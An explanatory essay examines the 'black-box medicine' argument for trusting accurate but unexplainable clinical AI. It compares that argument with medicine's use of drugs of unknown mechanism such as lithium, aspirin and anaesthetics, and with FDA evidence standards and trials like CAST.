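# The black-box medicine argument for accepting accurate AI without explanation

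## The argument and the terms it uses

The black-box medicine argument, found in medical ethics and the philosophy of technology, is that people may rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system of proven accuracy even when no one can explain its outputs. It starts from a comparison between two doctors. A psychiatrist prescribes lithium to a patient with bipolar disorder. Trials have shown that lithium steadies mood, and psychiatrists have prescribed it for decades, but researchers still cannot say why it works. A radiologist recalls a woman for a biopsy because an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, has marked her mammogram as suspicious. The classifier has a good record on earlier mammograms, but nobody, including its makers, can say what about this one produced the result. According to the argument, if the psychiatrist acts properly, so does the radiologist.

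The fullest statement of the argument comes from the philosopher Alex John London, in a 2019 essay in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed thirty-four publications on the question and found the literature divided between two figureheads: London, who puts accuracy first, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who would add explainability to the four standard principles of medical ethics (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice). The review found no consensus and no shift towards either side over the years. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, an article against straightforward uses of opaque AI by physicians, calls the argument the best objection to its own case. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, calls it the "proof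 is in the pudding" argument and rejects it.

### Terms

A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. A radiologist using such a system sees the mammogram go in and the word "suspicious" come out. The *mechanism of action* of a treatment is the chain of physical causes by which it produces its effect. For example, an antacid relieves heartburn because its alkali neutralises stomach acid. Lithium also has a mechanism of action, but nobody knows what it is.

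*Explainability* is the ability to give people an understandable account of why a system produced a given output. A program that predicts diabetes is explainable if a doctor can learn that this patient's weight and blood sugar raised her score. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, such as a chart that adds a point for each risk factor. Such models are not always less accurate than opaque ones. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites one for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scoring systems doctors already use. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, and it may not match what the model did. The usual example is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that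 seem to have influenced the output most.

*Validation* means testing a system for a stated use on cases its makers did not use to build it. For example, a team that built a classifier from one set of mammograms would validate it for screening by running it on other women's mammograms and checking the results against what doctors later found.

*Accuracy* is how often a system's outputs are correct, but for a yes-or-no test it doesn't show which kinds of errors the system makes. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women screened have cancer. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of the 10 cancers and 99 of the 990 healthy women, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that returned "healthy" for everyone would be 99% accurate but find no cancers.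 "Proven accuracy" therefore has to mean good performance on the measures that matter for the task, compared with the alternatives available to doctors.

A classifier is opaque because of the way engineers make it. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. Engineers feed the network images that doctors have labelled, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs come closer to the labels. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising a tumour. The engineers then test the finished network on a second set of labelled images.

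Training produces a long list of weights, often millions of them, and no single weight stands for "irregular border" or anything else a radiologist would recognise. Blackman and Veerapen point out that one could describe even the most complex algorithm completely, but the description would be too unwieldy for a human to understand. London adds that different initial settings can yield a different model, and that a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can alter which features matter. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019), however, Regina Barzilay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who works on a mammogram-reading model, calls the black-box problem a myth, partly because researchers have many methods for interpreting a model's results.

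### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Medicine rightly uses treatments whose mechanism of action nobody knows, once tests show that they work.
2. It is right to do so because such tests are more reliable than theories of mechanism.
3. An opaque model resembles such a treatment in the respects that matter.
4. Researchers can test the model's performance to a comparable standard.
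5. Requiring an explanation costs accuracy and adds nothing that makes up for the loss.

Therefore validated accuracy should outweigh explainability.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, they show only that a hospital may use an opaque classifier that has passed its tests. They don't show that it should prefer that classifier to a slightly less accurate one that a doctor can follow, or that it would be wrong to require both good tests and an explanation. Cinà and colleagues make this point in response to the appeal to trials, which they treat as a separate criticism of explainable AI from the appeal to accuracy. They argue that the appeal to trials sets up a false choice, because thorough evaluation should be the default whether or not a model is explainable. The conclusion therefore also needs premise 5, which is a claim about AI that no fact about lithium could establish.

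Blackman and Veerapen offer a short mathematical argument for the part of premise 5 that concerns cost. Take every algorithm that could perform some task, and let *A* be the best performance among them. The explainable algorithms are a subset of these. Their best performance, *E*, cannot then be higher than *A*:

*E* ≤ *A*

The inequality is correct, but it allows *E* to equal *A*, in which case requiring explainability loses no accuracy. It also compares the best algorithms that could exist, whereas a hospital chooses among the few that do, and Blackman and Veerapen grant that a particular explainable algorithm may outperform a particular opaque one. For the stroke model, the measured loss of accuracy from explainability was about zero. The inequality has no bearing on whether an explanation adds enough to justify losing accuracy.

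Premise 4 depends on a distinction from research on how people come to rely on machines. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) separates an automated system's performance (what it does and how reliably) from its process (how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation). Anyone who accepts the black-box medicine argument accepts evidence of performance in place of knowledge of process. Lee and See also reported that trust with a single basis can be fragile, but this finding is about how people's trust works and does not establish when trust is justified.

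### London's case and its conditions

London argues against the view, held by the computer scientist William Swartout in 1983, that a program giving medical advice must be able to explain what it is doing and justify why. London traces the idea behind it to the Greek notion of a *techne*, a productive craft whose practitioners know the causes of their results. Structural engineers come close to this ideal because they know the loads and materials, can work out how a bridge will behave, and can tell a layperson why one pillar has to stay and another could move.

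London argues that medicine's causal knowledge is incomplete, and he draws on Aristotle's contrast between the empiric, who has long experience but no theory, and a person who has only theory. The empiric knows that eating chicken keeps people healthy. The theorist knows that lean meat is healthy, but may not know that chicken is lean. Aristotle thinks it is best to have both kinds of knowledge, but if one must be missing, he would rather keep knowledge of particulars, because the success of an action depends on them. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, producing a result and verifying it can matter more than explaining it. Theories have also misled doctors badly. For example, surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies because of a mistaken account of how breast cancer recurs, until trials refuted it.

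This reading supports premises 1 and 2 better than premise 5. Aristotle's advice covers cases where no explanation is available. It gives less guidance where one is available but means accepting less accuracy.

London makes separate arguments for that case. One is about harm. A test that misses more disease or raises more false alarms than an available alternative leads to avoidable illness and death, so without assurance of some offsetting benefit, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Another is about what people want when they ask for interpretability. If they want a plausible rationale after a decision, humans and machines can both supply one, though it need not reveal how the decision was reached. If they want to step through every calculation, deep neural networks don't allow it, but neither do most human decisions. Doctors constantly adjust treatment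 for age, sex or other illnesses in ways that no trial has checked, relying on associations that colleagues cannot inspect. London doubts that stepping through a model would improve reliability enough to justify a loss of accuracy, because the model's associations need not be causal. For instance, a model may link a negative cocaine test with readmission to hospital, but a doctor who learns this still doesn't know how to prevent the readmission.

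London attaches strict conditions to accepting a system without an explanation. Regulators should confine the system to the specific tasks for which empirical tests have established its accuracy and reliability, and should discourage likely but unvalidated uses. Its data and methods should fit the decision it supports. Its makers should designate its uses, much as a drug has an indication, the condition and patient group for which a regulator has approved it. During development, testers should look for the limits beyond which accuracy breaks down, and should use several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics. Before deployment, prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, should compare the system with standard care on clinically important outcomes. Where people already do the same task, well-designed studies should compare them with the system. After deployment,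 hospitals should keep auditing the system and reassess its accuracy as clinical practice changes.

London's conclusion also rejects the priority of explanation only in domains where knowledge of the underlying causes is lacking. As it stands, the argument would not justify building a bridge on the basis of an opaque model's output, because the relevant causes are well understood.

### Looser versions

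Some later defenders keep the conditions. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) bases trust on rigorous validation and on studies of how a model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together. In wider discussion, though, people often make the comparison with drugs without including these conditions.

*What to Do about AI in Health?*, MIT's account of a conference its Jameel Clinic held on 4 December 2023, asks whether a "safe and effective" AI model must be fully explained to win approval, given that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a drug's mechanism to be understood before approving it. The answer depends almost entirely on what "safe and effective" means. A drug is safe and effective for a named condition, at a given dose, in a certain group of patients. The question does not specify the model's task,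 what it must outperform, or any later audit. An actual FDA decision would supply some of these details, because the agency reviews a medical device for an intended use, but the analogy alone does not make that clear.

In University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, the physician David Naylor criticises the belief that medicine needs randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, for everything. He says most of the new tools are diagnostic tests or predictive scores and are "not reasonably subject to the same type of testing", although developers must validate them and assess their impact. That may well be sensible for diagnostic tests, but it gives up much of premise 4, since a model that isn't tested the way drugs are has a weaker claim to be accepted the way drugs are. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, took the opposite position in Nabla's *AI in Healthcare*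 (2023), where he said the answer was testing and clinical trials more than explainability.

Barzilay compares AI to magnetic resonance imaging, which clinicians use without really understanding it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* likewise groups scanners and laboratory tests with paracetamol. But physicists and engineers understand how a scanner forms its image, so the scanner shows only that a doctor may rely on other people's understanding. Lithium is a better case for the argument because nobody understands how it works.

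The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest when people apply it to AI in general. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, reasons from vaccines and antidepressants to opaque AI systems of every sort. He still calls for rigorous testing before sale but doubts that an FDA-style regime would be practical or effective. Yet he says people can live with poorly understood drugs because the FDA's long process would very likely have exposed any hidden danger. It is also unclear what an "AI system" should be tested for if it has no designated use.

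Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns premise 5 into a thesis about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. If readable rules could capture everything an LLM does, they would amount to an expert system, a program that follows explicit rules. Expert systems have proved weaker than LLMs, so Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities lie in what the rules cannot capture. The argument seems weakest in its appeal to history, because the expert systems that fell short were only the ones people had managed to write. A set of rules equivalent to an LLM would by definition be as capable as the LLM. The record of the older programs suggests that nobody has written such a set, but gives no reason to think it impossible.

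## What medicine accepts without a known mechanism, and why

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about medicine, and their truth does not depend on AI. Doctors have used treatments they could not explain, some for more than a century. How much they did not know, and why they used the treatments anyway, varies considerably from case to case.

### Five treatments

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and people took it for pain and fever for 72 years before anyone knew what it did in the body. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops tissues from making prostaglandins, chemical messengers that sensitise nerves to pain and help to raise a fever. Other researchers traced the effect to an enzyme, cyclooxygenase, which aspirin permanently disables. This also explained why a small daily dose makes blood less likely to clot. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no nucleus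 and cannot replace the enzyme, so each one stays impaired for the rest of its roughly ten-day life. The explanation supported using aspirin to treat heart attacks, but it took a trial to show that this saved lives. In a trial published in 1988 of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, 9.4% of those who took aspirin for a month died of heart or blood-vessel disease within five weeks, against 11.8% of those who took a placebo.

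Doctors treat mania with lithium without knowing how it works. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed ten patients with mania. He had suspected that a toxin in patients' urine caused the illness, and while testing that idea he injected guinea pigs with lithium salts. The animals became placid, which may only have been a sign of poisoning. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou published a placebo-controlled trial in 1954, and the FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970. Laboratory work has since shown that lithium inhibits at least two enzymes that relay signals inside cells, but researchers have not established which of these effects, if any, steadies mood.

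Surgeons have depended on general anaesthetics since October 1846, when the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the smaller the dose that works. For most of the twentieth century, most researchers took this to mean that the drugs act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also inhibit the fat-free protein that makes fireflies glow, at about the concentrations that put animals to sleep. Researchers now know that propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, strengthens a receptor that quietens nerve cells, because mice with one altered building block in that receptor resist the drug. Inhaled anaesthetics seem to act on several proteins at once. Nobody yet knows how these effects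 cause unconsciousness.

Paracetamol was first given to patients in 1893 and has been a household painkiller since the 1950s. Doctors understand how an overdose kills much better than how a normal dose relieves pain. In an overdose, the liver turns part of the drug into a reactive substance that destroys liver cells once the body's protective glutathione runs out. Researchers discovered this in the 1970s, which led them to an antidote that replenishes glutathione. Aspirin relieves pain by blocking the enzyme cyclooxygenase, but paracetamol blocks it only weakly in inflamed tissue, so it cannot simply work like a milder aspirin. One current proposal is that the brain converts paracetamol into another compound that acts on pain pathways.

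The last case is a procedure, electroconvulsive therapy, in which a psychiatrist passes a current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient to cause a short seizure. Ugo Cerletti and Lucio Bini first used it in Rome in 1938, based on a theory that epilepsy and schizophrenia protect against each other. The theory was wrong, and the treatment works best for severe depression. A 2003 review pooled six trials, with 256 patients, in which the comparison group received the anaesthetic but no current. Real treatment lowered depression scores by 0.91 standard deviations more than the sham, which is a large effect, although critics point out that the trials were small and already decades old. Psychiatrists have also learned that a seizure isn't enough, since some ways of applying the current produce a full seizure but little improvement, and they still don't know how the treatment works.

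Under premise 1, medicine accepts a treatment once tests show that it works, and these histories fit that only loosely. Surgeons took up ether within months because they could see, without a control group, that patients lay still during amputations. Psychiatric hospitals used electroconvulsive therapy for about fifteen years before anyone compared it with a sham. Scherer goes back further, to Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of the 1790s, introduced when the leading theory blamed contagion on bad-smelling fumes and nobody had discovered viruses. Smallpox vaccination was very successful, but Jenner's evidence would not satisfy a regulator now.

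Thalidomide shows what can happen when doctors accept a drug with neither an explanation nor adequate tests. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The drug never reached the general US market because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict controls to prevent pregnancy. Nobody yet knew which protein the drug acted on, and Japanese researchers didn't identify it until 2010, but by 1998 regulators had trial results and knew which patients must never take the drug.

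### How many drugs lack a mechanism

Counts of unexplained drugs vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) cites published figures that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism of action. A target is the molecule, usually a protein, that a drug binds to. The team took 1,382 approved drugs from a public database and found 127 with no listed target. They excluded 49 of these, including skin treatments, diagnostic agents and drugs that act on something other than a protein, which left 78.

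A computer program then compared the chemical structure of each remaining drug with those of compounds known to bind some 2,500 targets, and the researchers searched the literature for confirmation. Most of the 78 already had a plausible published target that the database had missed. After a database update, only 13 FDA-approved drugs remained. In a larger worldwide collection, the number fell from 352 to 44. For seven drugs with no established target for their medical use, the team predicted a target and confirmed in the laboratory that the drug bound to it. The accepted account of one of them, the anti-nausea drug benzquinamide, proved to be false because the drug had hardly any effect on the receptors through which it was supposed to work.

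Far fewer drugs lack a known target than people who cite the older figures think. But knowing a drug's target is only the start of explaining how it works. Researchers have identified enzymes that lithium acts on, for example, though they don't know how this leads to a steadier mood.

Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs (8%) that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and for 12 of the 424 (3%) that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved. Of the FDA's 49, 32 were drugs that only the FDA had approved. Lau and Seifert suggest that the FDA is more willing to accept treatments that scientists do not fully understand. Their other categories are broad, such as "enzyme inhibitors" and "antibodies", so a drug could count as explained once researchers knew its target, even if they did not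 know how acting on that target helps the patient.

Some drugs still reach patients without a known mechanism because of how researchers look for them. In a target-based search, chemists choose a protein and look for a molecule that acts on it. In a phenotypic search, they try molecules on cells or animals and keep whatever produces the desired effect. According to Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, 37% of the drugs that were the first of their kind came from phenotypic searches. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development*, a review of laboratory and animal testing, adds that researchers may work out such a drug's mechanism during clinical trials, or may still not know it when the drug is approved.

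### What US law asks for

Since 1962, when Congress changed the law in response to thalidomide, companies have had to show that a drug works as well as that it is safe. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, describes the legal test as "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", on which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect under the conditions of use on its label. Such a study needs a valid comparison, a sound way of choosing and assigning participants, measures against bias such as keeping patients and doctors from knowing who takes what, a reliable measure of the outcome, and a proper analysis. These requirements are meant to separate the drug's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, the placebo effect and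 wishful observation. The FDA must also judge that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The definition does not mention mechanism. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives metformin, a widely used diabetes drug, as an example of a treatment whose mechanism remains unclear. It also notes that a well-understood mechanism can shorten or even remove the middle phase of testing in patients.

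The FDA sometimes accepts one good trial plus supporting evidence instead of the two trials it would otherwise expect, and several kinds of supporting evidence depend on mechanism. Trials of the same drug in a second disease count for more if the drug acts in the same way in both, and trials of related drugs count for more if the drugs share a mechanism. The FDA warns that a single trial at the usual level of statistical significance may not be enough when scientists understand neither the disease nor the drug well.

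The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. Let *α* be the probability that a useless drug passes the trial by luck, and *w* the probability that a working drug passes. Then the share of successful drugs that are in fact useless is

*F* = (1 − *p*)*α* / [(1 − *p*)*α* + *pw*]

*α* is usually 0.025. The results below assume that *w* is 0.9 and that a second, independent trial replaces *α* with *α*² and *w* with *w*².

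| Chance beforehand that the drug works | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 58% | 3.6% |

A convincing mechanism is one way of raising *p*. A drug with a 50% chance of working needs one positive trial to bring the risk of error below 3%, while a drug that started at 10% needs two. But after its two trials, the second drug has a lower risk of error than the first has after one, 0.7% against 2.7%. More trials can therefore make up for not knowing the mechanism, provided they are honest and unbiased, since repeating a biased trial repeats its error.

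Doctors can also learn from the label, the detailed document that goes with every prescription drug, that a drug's mechanism is unknown. For drugs approved since mid-2001, *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (Federal Register, 2006) requires the label to have a numbered "Mechanism of action" heading, under which the company must say if the mechanism is unknown. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has a similar requirement for older drugs.

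### How black the box is

The same label shows how much a company knows about a drug even when it cannot explain the mechanism. It describes the drug's chemistry, dose and strength, adverse reactions, interactions, toxicity in animals, the effects of an overdose, and the clinical studies. It covers pharmacokinetics, including how fast the body absorbs the drug, where the drug goes, how the liver or kidneys remove it and how long that takes. The FDA also reviews how the company makes the drug, to check that tablets are consistent.

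Psychiatrists know a good deal about lithium, even though they don't know how its presence in the brain affects a patient's mood. It is a chemical element, so its identity is not in doubt. They know the range of blood concentrations in which it usually helps, and that it becomes poisonous not far above that range. They also know that the kidneys clear it, so it builds up in patients who become dehydrated or start certain blood-pressure tablets. This causal knowledge lets them foresee and prevent harm by ordering regular blood tests and adjusting the dose.

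Pink Sheet's *AI And The ‘Black Box’ Problem* reports that an FDA official compared AI models to SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, at a meeting on AI in drug development. She said "it is not 0/1" whether a model is explainable, though people tend to think it is either fully explainable or a complete black box, and that one doesn't typically work with models one doesn't understand at all. Pharmacologists have established that SSRIs stop nerve cells from taking back the chemical messenger serotonin after releasing it, but she said "We have no clue" how that relieves depression or anxiety.

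Premise 1 is therefore true, but the drugs it describes are only partly black boxes. Medicine accepts not knowing how a drug's first effects in the body lead to the benefit, but it ordinarily requires knowledge of what the substance is, how much of it reaches the blood and what too much of it does. Regulators have sometimes allowed drugs onto the market without this knowledge, as the West German authorities did with thalidomide, and those decisions are now widely regarded as mistakes.

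### Where a good explanation misled

According to Premise 2, the reason for this tolerance is that tests are more reliable than theories of mechanism. The best evidence for this is a trial of heart drugs that began in 1987. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced frequent extra beats, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. It seemed to follow that the drugs would prevent deaths, and many cardiologists were already prescribing them for that purpose. Some thought it unethical to give such patients a placebo.

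The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recruited people who had had a heart attack in the previous two years and whose monitors showed at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Each patient tried up to three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, until one removed at least 80% of the extra beats. The investigators then randomly assigned the patients who responded either to stay on their drug or to switch to an identical placebo. The supposed mechanism had therefore been shown to operate in every patient in the comparison.

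In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide, after patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months. These death counts are from the 1991 final report.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

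The drugs caused about one more death than placebo for every 21 patients who took them. Moricizine did no better in a second stage of the trial, where 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

Cardiologists later found a likely reason. The drugs slow the electrical signal through heart muscle, and in a heart with a scar this can set up a circulating current that ends in a fatal rhythm. The original theory was right that the extra beats marked patients at risk and that the drugs suppressed them, but nobody had checked whether suppressing them reduced deaths. Without the trial, doctors would probably never have noticed the harm, since heart patients often die and no single death looked unusual.

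Radical mastectomy had a similar gap between theory and evidence. The American surgeon William Halsted held that breast cancer spreads outwards in an orderly way, so removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit would remove the cancer. Surgeons followed this theory for most of a century. A trial that began in 1971 assigned 1,665 women to this operation or to less extensive ones, and found no significant difference in survival after twenty-five years.

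In the 1990s cancer specialists reasoned that since chemotherapy kills tumour cells, several times the dose should kill more. High doses also destroy bone marrow, so doctors removed some marrow or blood-forming cells before treatment and returned them afterwards. Tens of thousands of women with breast cancer had these transplants. In a trial of women whose cancer had spread, published in 2000, 32% of those who had the transplant were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those on ordinary chemotherapy. The difference could have been due to chance, but the transplant did not deliver the benefit doctors had expected.

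Beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, is a less clear example of a mechanism misleading medicine. It neutralizes reactive molecules that damage DNA, so it should, in theory, protect against cancer. An American trial gave it, together with a form of vitamin A, to smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos. The trial was stopped early, in 1996, because those who took the supplements had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths than those on placebo. But surveys had also found less lung cancer among people who ate more fruit and vegetables, so the trial contradicted observational data as well as a theory. It therefore supports random assignment in particular.

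### How often explanations fail

Stories like these are a biased sample, because people rarely tell the story of a plausible theory that a trial confirmed. Drug industry figures are a better guide to how often plausible theories fail, because nearly every drug enters human testing with some biological reason to expect that it will work. David Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006–2015*, calculated that of every 100 drug programmes that entered the first phase of human trials, about 63 went on to the second, 19 to the third and 11 to an application for approval. Regulators approved fewer than 10. About half of the drugs that reached the third phase were not approved, despite the laboratory, animal and early human evidence behind them.

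Some of those drugs failed because they were toxic or because the company lost interest, so the figures overstate how often theory alone was wrong. They also include no comparison with molecules picked at random, which would presumably succeed far less than one time in ten. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease, a large effect for one kind of mechanistic evidence. Theories of mechanism evidently help researchers choose what to test, but they are much too unreliable to replace the test.

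Alzheimer's disease is a current example of the dispute. For decades drug companies tried to treat it by removing amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in patients' brains, and the drugs failed repeatedly. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to one of them, aducanumab, because it reduced amyloid, even though both of its main trials had ended early for lack of benefit. The EMA rejected the drug. According to Lau and Seifert, the agencies disagreed about whether less amyloid was good enough evidence of a better outcome. The theory that removing amyloid helps patients has since had some support from lecanemab, another drug that removes it. In a large trial, lecanemab slowed decline by about half a point on an 18-point scale, a modest effect that neither the theory nor the earlier failures had predicted.

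### The case for evidence of mechanism

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson dispute the idea that trials are enough on their own. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), they argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the outcome varies with the treatment, which is called difference-making, and that a mechanism connects the two. This is known as the Russo–Williamson thesis. They ask for both because each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a hidden common cause, and a mechanism may be real but outweighed by another one, as in the heart trial.

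A deliberately absurd trial illustrates the thesis. In 2000 the Israeli doctor Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 people who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier, randomly split them into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and shorter hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Almost nobody believes that the prayer caused them, since the patients had long since recovered or died. In the formula above, *p* is practically zero, so *F* is practically one, and a second such trial would hardly change anyone's mind. Readers who reject the result are rightly using their knowledge of mechanism to overrule a randomised trial.

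Medicine also has treatments that must be justified mainly by their mechanism. A baby born in 2024 had a deficiency of carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1, an enzyme that the liver needs to clear ammonia. The disease kills about half of affected infants early in life. Doctors in Philadelphia found the single wrong letter in the child's gene, built a gene editor to correct it, and gave the first infusion in February 2025. The child could then eat more protein while taking half the dose of the medicine that lowers ammonia. Nobody could have run a randomised trial, because the editor was made for one patient's mutation. Confidence that the treatment had worked depended on knowing each step by which the mutation caused ammonia to build up.

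Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then its chief medical officer, used this case to argue for a new route to approval, according to *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025), from the blood and biotherapies association AABB. The FDA then issued *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), draft guidance on individualised therapies for genetic conditions with a known biological cause. Under the draft, the agency still wants clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, along with laboratory and manufacturing data. A company with a good mechanism can study fewer patients, but it still has to study some.

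Jeremy Howick's *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011) gives the best-known reply on behalf of evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks well-run comparative studies above expert opinion and physiological reasoning. Howick, a philosopher, argues that a comparative study can by itself establish that a treatment works, if the effect is too large to be explained by bias or other plausible influences. Doctors who also required a known mechanism could not have prescribed aspirin before 1971. Howick grants that reasoning from mechanisms can be good evidence too, but only when the mechanism has no missing steps and the reasoning accounts for the body's tendency to respond in several ways at once. The gene editor comes close to meeting these conditions, but the heart drugs did not, because no one had tested the crucial step.

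The disagreement is partly about what "evidence of mechanism" means. If it means knowing what the mechanism is, lithium is a counterexample, since hardly any psychiatrist doubts that lithium works. If it means having good reason to think some mechanism exists, a large and careful trial can itself provide that reason, because something must connect the drug with the outcome once chance and bias are unlikely explanations. On this weaker reading, the thesis is compatible with using lithium and still explains why the prayer trial convinces nobody. This reading seems more defensible, but it also makes the thesis a much weaker objection to Howick.

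Premise 2 has to be read narrowly, because knowledge of mechanism is still useful when treatments can be tested. The FDA's rules give credit for it, and in rare diseases there may be little other evidence. The narrower claim is that, when the question is whether a treatment helps patients like those in the trial, good randomised evidence on outcomes that matter to patients should outweigh any argument from mechanism that the treatment should or shouldn't work, unless the supposed effect contradicts something much better established. If such evidence shows that the treatment helps, a gap in the explanation is no reason to withhold it, although doctors may still need the mechanism to judge whether the result applies to other kinds of patient.

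Under this narrower premise, a trial outweighs a theory when the two conflict. The premise doesn't imply that a trial alone is better evidence than a trial with a well-supported explanation, and the way the FDA weighs evidence, the combination is stronger.

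## How an opaque model differs from a drug of unknown mechanism

Medicine's acceptance of unexplained drugs supports the use of opaque AI only if premise 3 is true, meaning that an opaque model resembles such a drug in the respects that matter. A psychiatrist prescribing lithium and a radiologist using an image classifier lack different knowledge, although people call both the drug and the model black boxes. London's remarks on clinical judgement, which colleagues often cannot inspect, introduce a third kind of missing knowledge.

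### Three kinds of ignorance

| | What is unknown | Who lacks the knowledge | What people can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a drug acts on the body | The steps from the drug's first effects to the benefit | Everyone, including the manufacturer | The substance, the dose, the level in the blood, the patient's response |
| How a model reached an output | Which features of the case produced the output, and how they combined | Everyone, including the makers, although they can read every weight | The input, the effect of altering it, the model's record on other cases |
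| How a clinician reached a judgement | The mental process behind it | Colleagues and patients, and to a large extent the clinician | The reasons the clinician gives, a second opinion, the clinician's past results |

With lithium, the missing knowledge is biological, and researchers will need more experiments to get it. With a classifier, engineers already have the whole calculation and lack only a version that a person could follow. This makes a model easier to investigate than a drug in one way. A radiologist could run the same mammogram through the program a hundred times, changing the brightness or the woman's recorded age, without harming anyone. A psychiatrist cannot experiment this way with a patient's lithium.

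Premise 3 looks weaker when we consider where the gap in understanding lies. A psychiatrist chooses lithium because the patient has bipolar disorder and trials have shown that lithium helps such patients. The part nobody understands happens after the patient swallows the tablet. With an opaque model, the part nobody understands comes earlier, in the step from the facts about the patient to a conclusion about them, and doctors ordinarily give reasons for that step.

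In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch imagine a doctor who relies on a new blood test because it is more reliable than the old ones, without understanding how it works. Some specialist could explain the test, but nobody could explain a black-box model. Bjerring and Busch accept that some drugs have no expert explanation either, but reply that the doctor can still tell the patient about the trial participants, how researchers analysed the results and how large the effect was. They argue that even this basic information may not be available for a model, which might have combined the patient's education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy in a way that makes no sense to anybody.

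This claim seems too strong for a model that meets London's conditions. A prospective trial of a model also has participants, an analysis and a measured effect, and a doctor can report all of them. But the doctor cannot report which facts about a particular patient led to the model's output.

### The factors behind a prescription

A drug is the same substance for every patient, so its trials tested what the doctor is about to prescribe. A classifier also stays the same as long as its makers don't change the weights, but doctors act on its outputs, and each new mammogram produces a new output. Testers can establish how often the outputs are right, but they cannot have already tested the output for a new mammogram.

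The difference is smaller than it looks, because a drug trial also gives only an average. No psychiatrist knows in advance whether lithium will help a particular patient. The psychiatrist usually finds out, though, because mania that continues for weeks shows that the patient needs a different treatment, whereas a woman wrongly cleared by a classifier may not learn of the error for years. But some drugs' effects on a particular patient can't be observed either. Someone who takes a daily aspirin to prevent a heart attack will never know whether it prevented one.

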